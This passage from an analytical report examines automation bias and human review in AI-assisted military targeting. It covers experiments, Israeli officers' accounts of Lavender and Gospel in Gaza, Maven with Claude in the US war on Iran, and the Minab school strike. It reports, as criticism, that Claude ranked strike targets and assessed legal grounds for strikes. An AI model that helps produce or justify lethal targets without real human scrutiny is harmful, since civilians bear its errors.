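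Another approach is to make people judge before they see the machine's answer, or to withhold the answer until they ask for it. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such measures failed, especially among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

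Participants in two of the experiments above also made a judgement before receiving advice. Holbrook's participants answered before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. The cadets also answered first, and they seldom switched to a wrong answer. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so judging first may have helped in both, though evidently not enough for Holbrook's participants, who had nothing to check.

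The method has a further difficulty in targeting, because an officer who opens a file on a farmhouse already knows that the software has nominated it, so a first judgement is never really independent. An army could solve this by mixing harmless buildings into the queue, as suggested earlier, and asking the officer to judge every file from the original footage. This would take longer, since officers would have to examine material that the software was meant to spare them, but an army could do it for a sample of the files.

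### How far a headquarters differs from a laboratory

The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to a real headquarters. Most participants were students or online volunteers, and nobody died if a participant misidentified an aircraft. The West Point cadets come closest to the people who approve strikes, but they were still taking an introductory course on international relations and received a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey.

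Some differences between the laboratory and real targeting probably make the experimental results too pessimistic. An analyst on a planned strike may have days to study a building and may be able to consult colleagues and a legal adviser, while a cadet had ten seconds and no one to ask. Officers also know that an investigator may later question them about a mistake. But working in a group could make the problem worse if each person assumes that somebody else has checked. None of these experiments tested a full validation board, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

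The advice in these experiments was wrong much more often than useful targeting software could be, and rare mistakes are harder to catch. The robot in Holbrook's study disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right, and almost a third of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the software could therefore reduce the number of wrong nominations but make reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

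The careful reviewer in the earlier calculation caught 80 per cent of the wrong nominations, while the students in Skitka's experiment caught about a third of the wrong instructions, even with the evidence in front of them. An army claiming the higher figure should have to demonstrate it in exercises with its own staff, software and working hours. It could also use those exercises to measure whether its training makes any difference.

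### How much people disagree without a machine

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether careful human judgement provides a fixed standard for proportionality. Defenders of human control sometimes write as if it does, and as if software might erode that standard. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

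The experts and officers understood the principle and changed their answers when relevant facts changed, which was less true of the lay people. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on its answers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. These were answers to hypothetical questions, given before the war in Gaza, so they are poor evidence of how either army behaves.

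In another experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings, and their judgements also responded to facts that the law treats as relevant. People who respond to such facts have an advantage over an official who merely confirms a number. For example, if new information shows that a headquarters has moved, a competent officer should accept fewer civilian deaths for bombing the old building.

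The disagreement still weakens the claim that a human decision protects civilians. Suppose an attack on a radar would probably kill six people, and one officer would accept up to four deaths and another up to ten. Both are competent and have read the same file, but the attack would go ahead only if the second officer were on duty. The law allows some of this variation because reasonable commanders can differ, but a government that promises "a human will decide" has not specified how much protection civilians will have.

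Software would not solve this problem, because a model trained on commanders' decisions would reproduce their tolerance for civilian deaths. A model trained on American officers' decisions would presumably allow more civilian deaths than one trained on Israeli officers' decisions, at least if the officers decided as they answered in the survey.

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that because nobody can say exactly how many civilian deaths would be excessive, the principle of proportionality should govern the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards. That is sensible, and it means the strongest case for human judgement lies outside the final weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. People who disagree about whether six deaths are excessive can still agree that somebody should check whether those six people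 could be kept out of danger.

### What officers and the public accept

Surveys measure which uses of military AI people find acceptable. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on American cadets and officers, which found some trust in AI in principle but a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight. The West Point cadets were similarly more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way.

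Such opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. In the West Point experiment, neither general trust in AI nor knowledge of it predicted who would follow wrong advice, once the researchers controlled for participants' group. People's opinion of the particular adviser may matter more. Holbrook's participants were more likely to give way to the robot if they rated it as intelligent. An army that wants to know whether its officers rely too much on a program should therefore test them on that program rather than survey them about AI in general.

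*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of the public. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

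People were less comfortable with lethal uses than with non-lethal ones. The fully autonomous system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Using AI to identify targets for future air strikes was more popular. The survey did not include Israel, Russia or Ukraine, where people have more direct experience of such systems.

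The best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society in general, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was related to lower support for the fully autonomous system, but was hardly related to support for the six uses together. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may fear falling behind rivals that already have the technology, though they cannot confirm this from the survey.

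A government could fairly cite these results as evidence that the public does not reject targeting software, but not as evidence that human review of such software works. The question about air-strike targets did not specify how often the AI was wrong, who would check its suggestions or how long they would have. Respondents who found this use of AI acceptable may have assumed that a person would catch its mistakes, which most of the radiologists failed to do.

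## Accounts from Gaza and from users of Maven

The cadets, radiologists and students in these experiments had never approved a real strike, but people who worked on real strikes have described how they did it. Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously to journalists about the war in Gaza, and most criticised what they had taken part in. American commanders, officials and contractors have talked about Maven, often on stage, and most praised it. Both groups have reasons to stress some facts and leave out others, so it matters who said what and how they could know it.

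### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

+972 Magazine published *A mass assassination factory* in November 2023, less than two months into the war. The magazine, which is critical of Israel's conduct, worked with its Hebrew sister site Local Call and based the article on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The interviewees described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), software that processes surveillance data and proposes buildings to bomb, including the homes of people the army suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in Gaza.

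The army has confirmed that it uses Gospel to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that in the 2021 war a machine in the army's targeting division generated 100 new targets a day, whereas staff had once produced about 50 a year. An officer from that division described working through a checklist with no time to look deeply into any target, and said the number of targets was what counted. A former officer said a person would look over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

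The Lavender software proposes people as targets. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. They said the software gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person is to be an active militant. Developers train it on data about known militants, and it then searches the rest of the population for the same characteristics.

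A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Many innocent people also change phones and move house often during a war. One of the officers said that people in Gaza lose their phones or pass them on to relatives all the time.

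The army then sets a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. Four officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said this was the peak, and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. B. also said that the army lowered the cut-off for attacks on days when too few people scored high enough.

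Other programs located the marked men. One, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them and alerted a targeting officer when one entered his family's home. The officers said the army preferred to strike there because a home was the easiest place to find someone, although it is also where a man is most likely to be with his children. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system without asking a superior, because the number of attacks had fallen. On several occasions the bomb fell after the man had left the house, because nobody had checked again that he was there.

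### Twenty seconds and fifteen civilians

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war the army allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas. After that, staff were required to check only that a supposed junior militant was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

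This check could not catch the errors the officers considered most common. If a Hamas member gave his phone to his brother, the brother's voice would pass. The voice of a policeman, a rescue worker or a man who shared a militant's name and nickname would also pass.

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 were errors, the army had marked 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. However, the staff who checked the names tested for a link to Hamas, which people who do not fight can also have. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom this person did not consider militants. The army also moved the cut-off, and a lower cut-off normally lets in more errors. These problems matter more than the size of the sample, since even a random sample of only 300 names would probably give a rate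 within four percentage points of the true one.

The peak figure of 37,000 suggests an error rate above 10 per cent. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if Lavender missed almost no one. More likely, the army was by then using a broader definition of "operative", or Lavender's accuracy had fallen below 90 per cent.

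The officers also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. One said the army permitted up to 20 for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. remembered 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. For senior commanders the army sometimes accepted more than 100, and one source put the figure at about 300 for the strike that killed the brigade commander Ayman Nofal. By comparison, an American general who helped direct the campaign against Islamic State said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. Three of the Israeli officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive bombs.

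These limits probably mattered more than the software's errors. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, each with one suspected militant and 15 bystanders, and kills everyone inside. If ten of the suspects are not militants, the attacks kill 1,510 civilians. Perfect software would have spared those ten men and the 150 people around them. If the army had used the same faulty software but attacked 100 homes with five bystanders in each, it would have killed 510 civilians. Many real homes held fewer people than the limit, so this is not an estimate of what happened in Gaza. Better software would not have lowered the limit, because commanders set it.

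### How well supported the testimony is

The much-quoted figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer describing a personal routine. Fortune (2024) could not verify the Lavender account, whose sources are all unnamed. The sources also disagree about timing. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. An officer called A. remembered the high limits on civilian deaths lasting for most of A.'s service. The officers may have served in different units, but the number of people killed under these rules depends partly on when the rules applied.

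The two investigations also differ on whether the army knew how many civilians a strike would harm. In the first, a source said the army knew the exact number for each strike on a home. In the second, B. said at first officers "didn't really count people" because they couldn't tell who was at home. Both accounts could be true if each file contained a figure and nobody checked whether it was still right.

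There are good reasons to believe the officers about the general routine. Several admitted to things that could expose them to blame, and one had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Another defended the system and argued that in war it was not worth spending an officer's time on a junior militant. B. trusted the statistics more than the judgment of "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", which someone who only wanted to discredit the machine would be unlikely to say. In *Kill Lists*, published in the London Review of Books, Goodfriend reports that other sources confirmed the wide use of all three systems. That supports the claim that the army used them, but not any particular error rate.

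### The army's reply

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, answered the allegations in a statement to the Guardian. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the statement on April 3, the day the Lavender investigation came out. The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said that commanders assess the military advantage and the expected civilian harm separately for each target, never by category. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and rejected any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

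Much of the statement concerns what the army's directives require. They may well require analysts to examine each target independently, but B. may still have spent 20 seconds on each one. The army did not say how long analysts took or how many nominations they rejected, which would have addressed the allegation directly.

The description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav". The colonel described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said that officers rank the results and set a threshold. The army could reply that this was a different program. The colonel also said that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the official position.

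*Expedient or Reckless* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the checks that followed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to AI use that is "more about speed than accuracy".

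### Arguments about lawfulness

The army's legal defence starts from the rule that forces may attack members of an armed group's military wing even at home, which its critics mostly accept. Even A., who condemned the civilian limits, called killing a Hamas soldier clearly legitimate. The army also relies on the rule against judging proportionality in hindsight, and accuses Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians. The officers partly agreed with that accusation, but said no military activity took place in most of the homes they bombed.

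Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risks violating IHL, especially the rule of distinction. This is a weaker claim than calling particular strikes war crimes, which would require evidence about those strikes.

The procedure, as the army describes it, includes the judgements that the law requires, but the practice the officers described would be very hard to defend. The army's preset limits, like NATO's, did not remove the duty to weigh each attack separately, and the officers said that nobody did so for junior militants. Working for a government that Hamas runs does not make a policeman or rescue worker a fighter, so a definition of "operative" that included such people would put civilians on the list even if the software made no errors.

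The error rate is harder to judge under IHL, which sets no acceptable percentage. The army chose to strike these men at home because they kept returning there, and a junior militant who sleeps at home will probably be there tomorrow. An officer could therefore have spent another day finding out who was using the phone, in most cases with little loss of military advantage. A defender of the army could argue that a list that is 90 per cent correct may be better than what human analysts produced before, although there is no published error rate for the older method, which the army called "incrimination" and which required an officer to cross-check the evidence against each person. This argument would have some force if analysts had no feasible way to check further.

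The shortage of staff is not a convincing excuse either. Kochavi said the targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. A hundred of them, working eight-hour shifts and spending half an hour on each name, could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 23 days. Half an hour would have let a reviewer look at the evidence, though some cases would have needed longer.

### From detection to strike in Maven

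The most detailed public demonstration of Maven took place at a Palantir conference in March 2026. In *Multi-Domain AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the audience how a user moves from a picture to an attack.

Once computer vision has marked a vehicle in live drone video, the user nominates it as a target. It then appears on a target board, where columns show whether each target is awaiting action, under attack or finished. The software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons. In the demonstration, it ranked them by munition, fuel and the time they needed to reach the target, which was four minutes and 23 seconds for the top match. After the user selects a match and the attack takes place, the same program displays the damage assessment. Stanley said the whole process used to take hours and require eight or nine separate systems.

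The ranking criteria that the Pentagon and Palantir chose to advertise in the demonstration did not include expected civilian harm. American forces may still consider it, because users can change the criteria and legal advisers may do their work elsewhere. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the plans Maven generated for strike units also covered the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

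The last steps before a strike can also be automatic. In Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, company representatives say that once a person approves a target, the software passes the data to the weapon. In one example, it sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. The approval on the ground was probably the last decision by someone who could see the intelligence, since the pilot received little more than a location.

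### What Claude does in the system

Maven used computer-vision models before it used language models. Palantir began to offer Anthropic's Claude on classified networks in late 2024, and CSIS reports that Claude has since powered Maven's language functions. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, search documents and have the model look for patterns over time in thousands of detections.

Sources differ on the part Maven with Claude played in the war with Iran. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* cites two people familiar with the system who said that, while the military was planning a possible attack, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The journalist Katrina Manson, in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, says that language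 models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets through computer vision.

The two descriptions are compatible. A vision model might detect a launcher in an image, and Claude might then combine that detection with intelligence reports and rank the launcher eleventh on a list. Claude would not have found the launcher, but its ranking would affect whether a commander considered it. An approver would need to know which model produced the coordinates and which produced the ranking, because the two models make different kinds of mistakes.

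The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a more troubling claim from the Guardian, that the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. It is unknown how much weight anyone gives that evaluation. If the software only reminds a lawyer which questions to ask, it could help. But if it drafts the justification for a target it has just recommended, a hurried lawyer may read a well-written argument for the attack and no argument against it.

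The dispute over Anthropic's contract has not ended the use of such models. The military planned to keep using Claude until a replacement was ready, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a partial reprint of the Post's report. CSIS could not say which other companies' models would replace it in Maven.

### Accuracy and staffing

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old and not impressive. Military Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan managed only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people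 stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

A program's confidence score may not reveal such failures. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system, separate from Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, with a confidence score of 90 per cent. An officer who relied on that score would have been worse off than one who had no score.

CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy rate. Iran's fixed military bases are also easier to recognise than camouflaged vehicles in Ukraine. These rates measure how well the software can tell a truck from a tank, and even perfect recognition of trucks would not show which ones carried flour. An approver would find it more useful to know how often analysts are right when they work with Maven, since people and software may correct each other's mistakes or share them.

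The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison appears to come from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET of how the military developed Maven. The study leaves out the details of how Maven is used. The staffing comparison sets an exercise against a war, and it measures output but not how many targets were wrong.

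Supporters of Maven say it gives analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the project at its start, said staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, each person would have about 33 times as long for analysis. But the exercise reduced the staff by a factor of 100, so the smaller cell would have only a third as much analysis time in total for the same set of targets. Cukor's percentages were surely rough, and software can also do some of the analysis. Still, an army gets more time for checking only if it keeps enough people to do it, and the Pentagon advertises Maven partly as a way to manage with fewer people.

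### The campaign against Iran

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The first day was not typical of the period that followed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Commentators derived the figure of 86 seconds per decision from the first day's pace. The figure is a poor guide to the time spent on targets that planners had chosen before the war, and the Post's account of the planning suggests there were many of these. Analysts might have studied a radar station for weeks. Lack of time is a greater concern for targets that appeared during the fighting. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, told an audience that the command's system could "dynamically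 prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports. If he meant dynamic targeting in the doctrinal sense, most of the checks on those targets would have to happen within a day.

GZERO Media (2026) gives a still higher figure from Manson, who says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. The larger number comes from a single official and describes capacity. American forces attacked far fewer targets than that each day, and a person may later reject a target that the system has processed.

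Commanders insist that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who succeeded Kurilla, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This plausibly describes the search for information, but speed conflicts with smarter decisions whenever those would take longer, for instance because a drone has to watch a building until evening.

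In an interview for Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson said that in 2023 and 2024, before the military added Claude, Maven's developers had identified six points in the decision process where a human took part. At that time, software was replacing the human at three of them and leaving a supervisory role at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike, but Manson told GZERO Media that the process had become so fast that the ability to cross-check was eroding.

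### The approvers compared

The Israeli officers describe one person's work on one kind of target, while most of the American accounts describe a whole system. The table therefore compares them only roughly.

| | Gaza, as the officers describe it | Gaza, as the army describes it | Maven, as officials and reporters describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver saw | For junior militants, a marked name and enough to tell the person's sex | Intelligence from several sources, which an analyst examined independently | A detection on a map, with access to sensor feeds and a ranked list of weapons |
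| Time for each target | About 20 seconds for one officer, plus a check of expected civilian deaths | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; minutes for the demonstrated workflow |
| Who could refuse | Staff could reject a woman or a home over the civilian limit | Analysts and commanders, after an individual assessment | Analysts who validate detections, and the commander |

Maven's users seem to have had far more material to check than B. did. An analyst who doubts a detection can open the video behind it, whereas B. could not have learned much about a man from the sound of his voice. But the video helps only if the user opens it, and nobody outside the military knows how often users do so during a campaign. Manson has called on the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources confirm each target.

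The power to refuse a target also differed in practice. The Israeli officers said that commanders wanted them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and shouted at them for more targets. The officer with the 1,200 names found it easy to add names. Refusing a target did little to slow the pace, because there was always another one.

Early users of Maven had more freedom to stop using it. When the project sent its first algorithms to American drone analysts in Somalia, the on-screen boxes flickered on and off and marked everything in view. The analysts found the boxes distracting and soon stopped using the software. They tried it again only after the team sent someone to work alongside them and improve the display, and they accepted it after it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. This is a useful way to work with such a tool, but it depended on the analysts being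 able to return to their old methods. A cell of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 cannot keep up without the software.

### Whether the strikes would have happened without AI

Testimony is good evidence of routines and pressures, because officers know what they did and what their superiors demanded. It is poor evidence of error rates, because an officer who approves a strike on a house in 20 seconds and moves on to the next one rarely learns who was inside.

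The officers also cannot know how the war would have gone without the software. Still, the case that AI increased the bombing in Gaza is fairly strong. Intelligence sources said that the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In this war it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days and did not run out. The army could hardly have listed tens of thousands of junior militants so quickly without Lavender.

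However, the pace of strikes was highest before the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. The army struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, about 540 a day, compared with about 410 a day over the following month. Half of those early targets were what the army called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which it can find on a map. Commanders had also decided that they could bomb any Hamas fighter at home, whatever his rank. This made the list too long for people to handle, so they turned to software. Without AI, they might have attacked fewer homes, or they might have bombed whole neighbourhoods with less information about who lived there.

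The same uncertainty applies to Iran. Manson, who has reported on Maven's use there, cautions that AI may not be the reason the United States could hit 1,000 targets in a day, since it had a large air force and time to plan. Finding out what the software contributed would require comparing its nominations with the targets that people found on their own, and with what was at each site. An official inquiry can request the records needed for this, which anonymous officers cannot hand over. The Pentagon opened one such inquiry after a missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war.

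## Official inquiries into mistaken strikes

Official investigators of three disasters before the one in Minab used recordings, computer logs and statements to determine the extent of machine and human error.

### Three earlier mistakes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry examined tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported a descent and a military code. Fogarty attributed this to stress and an unconscious effort to make the data fit the attack they expected. The displays made the mistake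 easier because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings themselves.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two coalition jets that the Patriot software had misclassified as missiles. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two, after the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and that their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. That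 training might suit a mass missile attack, but in this war Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With thousands of friendly flights for every hostile missile, even a very accurate classifier will produce some false alarms.

An American drone destroyed a white Toyota in Kabul on August 29, 2021. Analysts expecting a car bomb attack had followed the car for about eight hours and mistaken its water containers for explosives. No targeting software is known to have proposed the car as a target. American officials said the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs, but The New York Times found that it had killed ten members of one family, including seven children. The driver worked for an American aid group. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication and found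 no violation of the law. He recommended assigning some staff to challenge the analysts' interpretations.

A clearer display of the data might have prevented the mistake on the Vincennes. The Patriot crew needed information from outside their own system, but the British inquiry found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to get a fuller picture of the airspace. In Kabul, eight hours of watching didn't correct the analysts' expectation, and more footage might only have made them more certain of it. Time alone is therefore a weak safeguard if everyone looking at a target already believes the same thing about it.

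### The site in Minab

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that ran in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the strike on the school in Minab. It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Because the Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, nearly everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from people whom outsiders cannot identify or question. The site's history is much better established because anyone can check it in commercial satellite images.

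The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school occupied a two-storey building that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base. Images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) adds that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, and that new walls separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings in 2022.

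The base next to the school was still in use. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes images from December 2025 in which people are standing in front of the school and the compound has longer walls, new gates and two probable guard posts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that online maps mark the living quarters of an IRGC brigade about 165 yards from the school. American planners therefore had a real military objective at this site. Their record of the site needed a new boundary, which is easier to overlook than the closure of a whole base.

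One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a June report on the inquiry, the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, MIDB. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

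The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the armed forces, still labelled the school as military when it passed the data to US Central Command (Centcom). Each site in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff. If people who know the system cannot say which, each may well have assumed that the other was doing the work. The New York Times notes that Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

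The age of the satellite images may not fully explain the mistake. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, but the Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image in which the painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings are visible. Unless the officials' images were older or much less clear, the officials may have mistaken a visible school for part of a base, much as the analysts in Kabul mistook containers of water for explosives.

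### The last weeks before the attack

Centcom's databases also contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to Zachary Cohen of CNN (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Three sources told CNN that, according to the messages, the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, 2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as alerts built into the platform staff use to develop targets. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders ignored them for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

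These reports don't give the number of files that carried an alert. If most did, a commander could not have used the alert to tell which sites to worry about, and clicking past it may have become routine. This explanation is plausible, but it is a poor excuse because staff could have reviewed the flagged sites in towns first.

The Trump administration created the rush itself by demanding an overwhelming opening attack in the last days of February. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, which left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Planners had also added hundreds of sites in the preceding weeks, though it is unclear whether the school was among them. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste in combat, especially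 when a state starts the operation by choice.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such teams help commanders check that targets are military (Michigan Public, 2026). No one on Centcom's team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was due both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. The review was optional but had become routine in recent years.

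Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This led to an error of omission like those in Skitka's flight simulator, but the students there had an aid designed to announce the events they missed. If Maven had no such function for old records, the absence of a warning was not evidence that the records were current.

The site went into Maven with its old label, along with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials said that preparing such lists, which had once taken staff hours, took several minutes. The proposal then went through further human reviews. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military remained high at each review.

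A three-star commander usually gives approval, but nobody has publicly identified the person who approved this target. The description of the target is also uncertain. One person told The Washington Post that the approved target was a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the missiles had missed it or the planners had confused it with the school. The preliminary inquiry suggests confusion rather than a miss, since the New York Times's sources say the DIA had labelled the school building itself as a target.

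### The strike and the number of dead

The attack on Minab began about an hour after the first American and Israeli strikes of the war. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45 a.m., and satellite images from about 15 minutes earlier show no damage. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that some were children of IRGC officers and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority.

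Accounts differ on the number and timing of the missiles. The timing matters legally because an attacker must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Just Security reports three hits and says that after the first, the principal moved the children to a prayer room and telephoned parents before the second missile struck that room. Bloomberg's sources described two missiles. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, told The Washington Post that the school had phoned before the first missile hit it. He said he was waiting at the door when the first explosion came, and that two more followed within five or ten seconds. If the missiles arrived seconds apart, nobody could have reacted, but if there was time for phone calls between them, investigators need to establish whether anyone was watching and could still have diverted or destroyed the later missiles.

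Published death tolls for the Minab school strike range from just over 150 to 182. UN News (2026) reported an early figure from the chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cited one from the news outlet Drop Site News, and DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gave the count by Minab's prosecutor.

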